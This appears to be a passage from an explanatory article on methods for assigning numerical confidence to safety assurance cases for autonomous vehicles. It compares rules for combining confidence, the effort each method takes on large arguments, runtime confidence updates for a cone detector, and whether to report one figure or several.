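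Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the 21-hazard example that reviewers would have rejected the faulty proof before anyone took an average. For the incomplete hazard list, they treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it. If confidence from the other support is 90%, confidence in the top claim is 76.5% when confidence in the list's completeness is 85%, and about 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

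They also choose the rule for combining subclaims according to how the subclaims support the parent. The next table uses their example, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims support the parent | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must be true, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible problems | Average | 85% |
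| All address the same problems | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each checks the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Adding the doubts is another use of the union bound. Depending on which rule the assessor chooses, the same three inputs give a result anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of rule can matter more than the evidence.

A weighted average can overstate confidence in the parent claim. In another example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone and 10% from other cases, and confidence in the corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, a reasonable estimate of the share of risk that engineers have dealt with. But if the parent claim is that they have dealt with all of the risk, its probability can't be higher than 80%, the figure for the weakest subclaim.

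Multiplying by the confidence in a sideclaim can also lower the result too much. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, together they give 99.5%. If the assessor is 90% confident that they are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule reduces this to about 89.5%, which is less than testing gives alone. Using the 95% from testing for the case where they are not independent gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

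Checking an argument's logic before assigning probabilities removes the most absurd results, but it relies on reviewers to notice a bad proof or a missing hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby don't measure how often reviewers notice such flaws.

### What happens as arguments grow

Real arguments are much larger than these examples. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate how much work three methods would take: a Bayesian network method, a Dempster–Shafer method and Certus, their own language for combining verbal ratings that run from "reject" to "certain". They based the size of their model argument on six published cases with 261 to 503 nodes each, including those for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system, a medical ventilator and pipeline inspection.

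For an argument with about 357 nodes, the model gives these figures when software supplies sensible defaults for four steps in five:

| Method | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 |

Without defaults, the Bayesian network needs 971 decisions, the Dempster–Shafer method needs 1,716, and Certus needs more than 10,000 because its user might have to write a rule for every combination of nine ratings. With defaults, the work in all three methods grows roughly in proportion to the size of the argument.

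The hours depend on timings that Diemert and Weber chose by intuition: five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a link. The Dempster–Shafer method takes so long mainly because it requires two ratings per piece of evidence, each counted as five minutes. If the second rating took no extra time, the total would drop to about 15 hours. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but a few days of work seems reasonable for a safety-critical product.

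Diemert and Weber don't calculate what happens to confidence in larger arguments, but it depends on the rule used to combine confidence in the evidence. Their model argument has 132 pieces of evidence. If each deserves 99% confidence, adding the doubts gives 0% confidence in the top claim, multiplying the confidences gives 27% and averaging them gives 99%. To keep 90% confidence in the top claim when adding the doubts, the assessor would need more than 99.92% confidence in every piece. Bloomfield and Rushby now reserve adding doubts and multiplying confidences for special cases, because these rules always give very low confidence in large arguments.

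### Updating confidence while the system runs

An assessor's confidence should also change with experience on the road. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, demonstrate a way to do this on a simulated detector of traffic cones. A monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method converts these counts into an opinion and uses it to update the existing opinion about the detector. It first pools the new evidence with the old, then moves some belief directly to disbelief if there were violations.

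Suppose the detector's opinion is (0.9, 0, 0.1), equivalent to 18 good frames, and the next ten frames include three violations. Pooling gives a belief of 25/30, or 0.83. The new frames give a belief of 3/12 in a violation, and if the second step moves that share out of the detector's belief, 0.83 falls to about 0.63. Returning to 0.9 would take nine sets of ten clean frames, compared with two if the method only pooled the counts. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues departed from Bayes' rule in this way so that violations would lower belief quickly. The result is more useful as an alarm than as an estimate of the probability that the claim is true.

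The monitor requires the true number of cones. A simulator can supply this, but a real car would need another sensor or later human labelling. The method also assumes that successive sets of frames are independent, although neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. As published, the monitor counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, just as a contract holds whenever its assumption fails, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector.

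A different problem with the starting opinion is that it doesn't depend on the detection rate being claimed. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which Herd, Heinemann and colleagues turn into a belief of 0.956 and a disbelief of 0.043 before adding some extra uncertainty. Those figures describe how often the detector finds a cone. The counts would make it almost certain that the detector finds at least 90% of cones and would almost refute a claim that it finds at least 99%, but the formula gives the same opinion for both claims.

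### Comparison with ScenicProver's assurance case

ScenicProver also generates a tree of claims with numbers attached, but its numbers describe frequencies. In the braking example, neither the 94.59% bound nor its 99.8% confidence measures belief in the argument. The printed case lists the assumptions, but the actuator's is the only assumed contract with a probability below 100%, and conditions such as "the car is always in a lane" have no probability.

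An assessor could add such doubts with the formula for overall risk. Suppose one is 90% confident in the radar and laser guarantees, and uses 91.55%, the bound that doesn't need them, as a fallback. Treating the bounds as if they were the true rates gives a failure rate of

$$0.9\times 5.41\% + 0.1\times 8.45\% = 5.7\% .$$

The doubt adds only 0.3 percentage points because the fallback bound is nearly as good. The conflict between the published counts would justify much less than 90% confidence, but even with zero confidence the rate is only 8.45%. Doubt about the simulator is harder to include because both bounds depend on it, so neither can serve as a fallback if the simulator is wrong.

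### One number or several

Decision makers have good reasons to want a single figure. Safety standards call for more evidence where failure would do more harm, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a number helps engineers decide where to save effort on less dangerous items. A number also makes arguments easier to compare. Words can be dangerously vague, as when officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the rocket's seals in cold weather.

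Zheng and colleagues object that proofs, statistics, simulations and field observations differ fundamentally in strength and "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score". They want an assurance case to show what each piece of evidence depends on, so that engineers who replace a component know which evidence to renew. Engineers who install a new camera can't work out from a score of 92% whether that score is still valid.

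SRI's *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on Assurance 2.0, says that assessors use probabilistic doubt only to track weak parts of an argument, compare arguments and assess remaining risks, not to make overall decisions. This makes the disagreement narrower than it sounds. These uses are easier to defend than setting a minimum figure for accepting a system, since the choice of combining rule alone can change the figure for the top-level claim from 55% to 99.7%.

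A regulator must still approve or reject the car, and weigh the doubts somehow. For the braking example, an assessor could report that the bound is 94.59% if the sensor guarantees are true and 91.55% if they are not, and that both figures assume an accurate simulator. This shows how much each doubt matters without requiring anyone to invent a probability for it.
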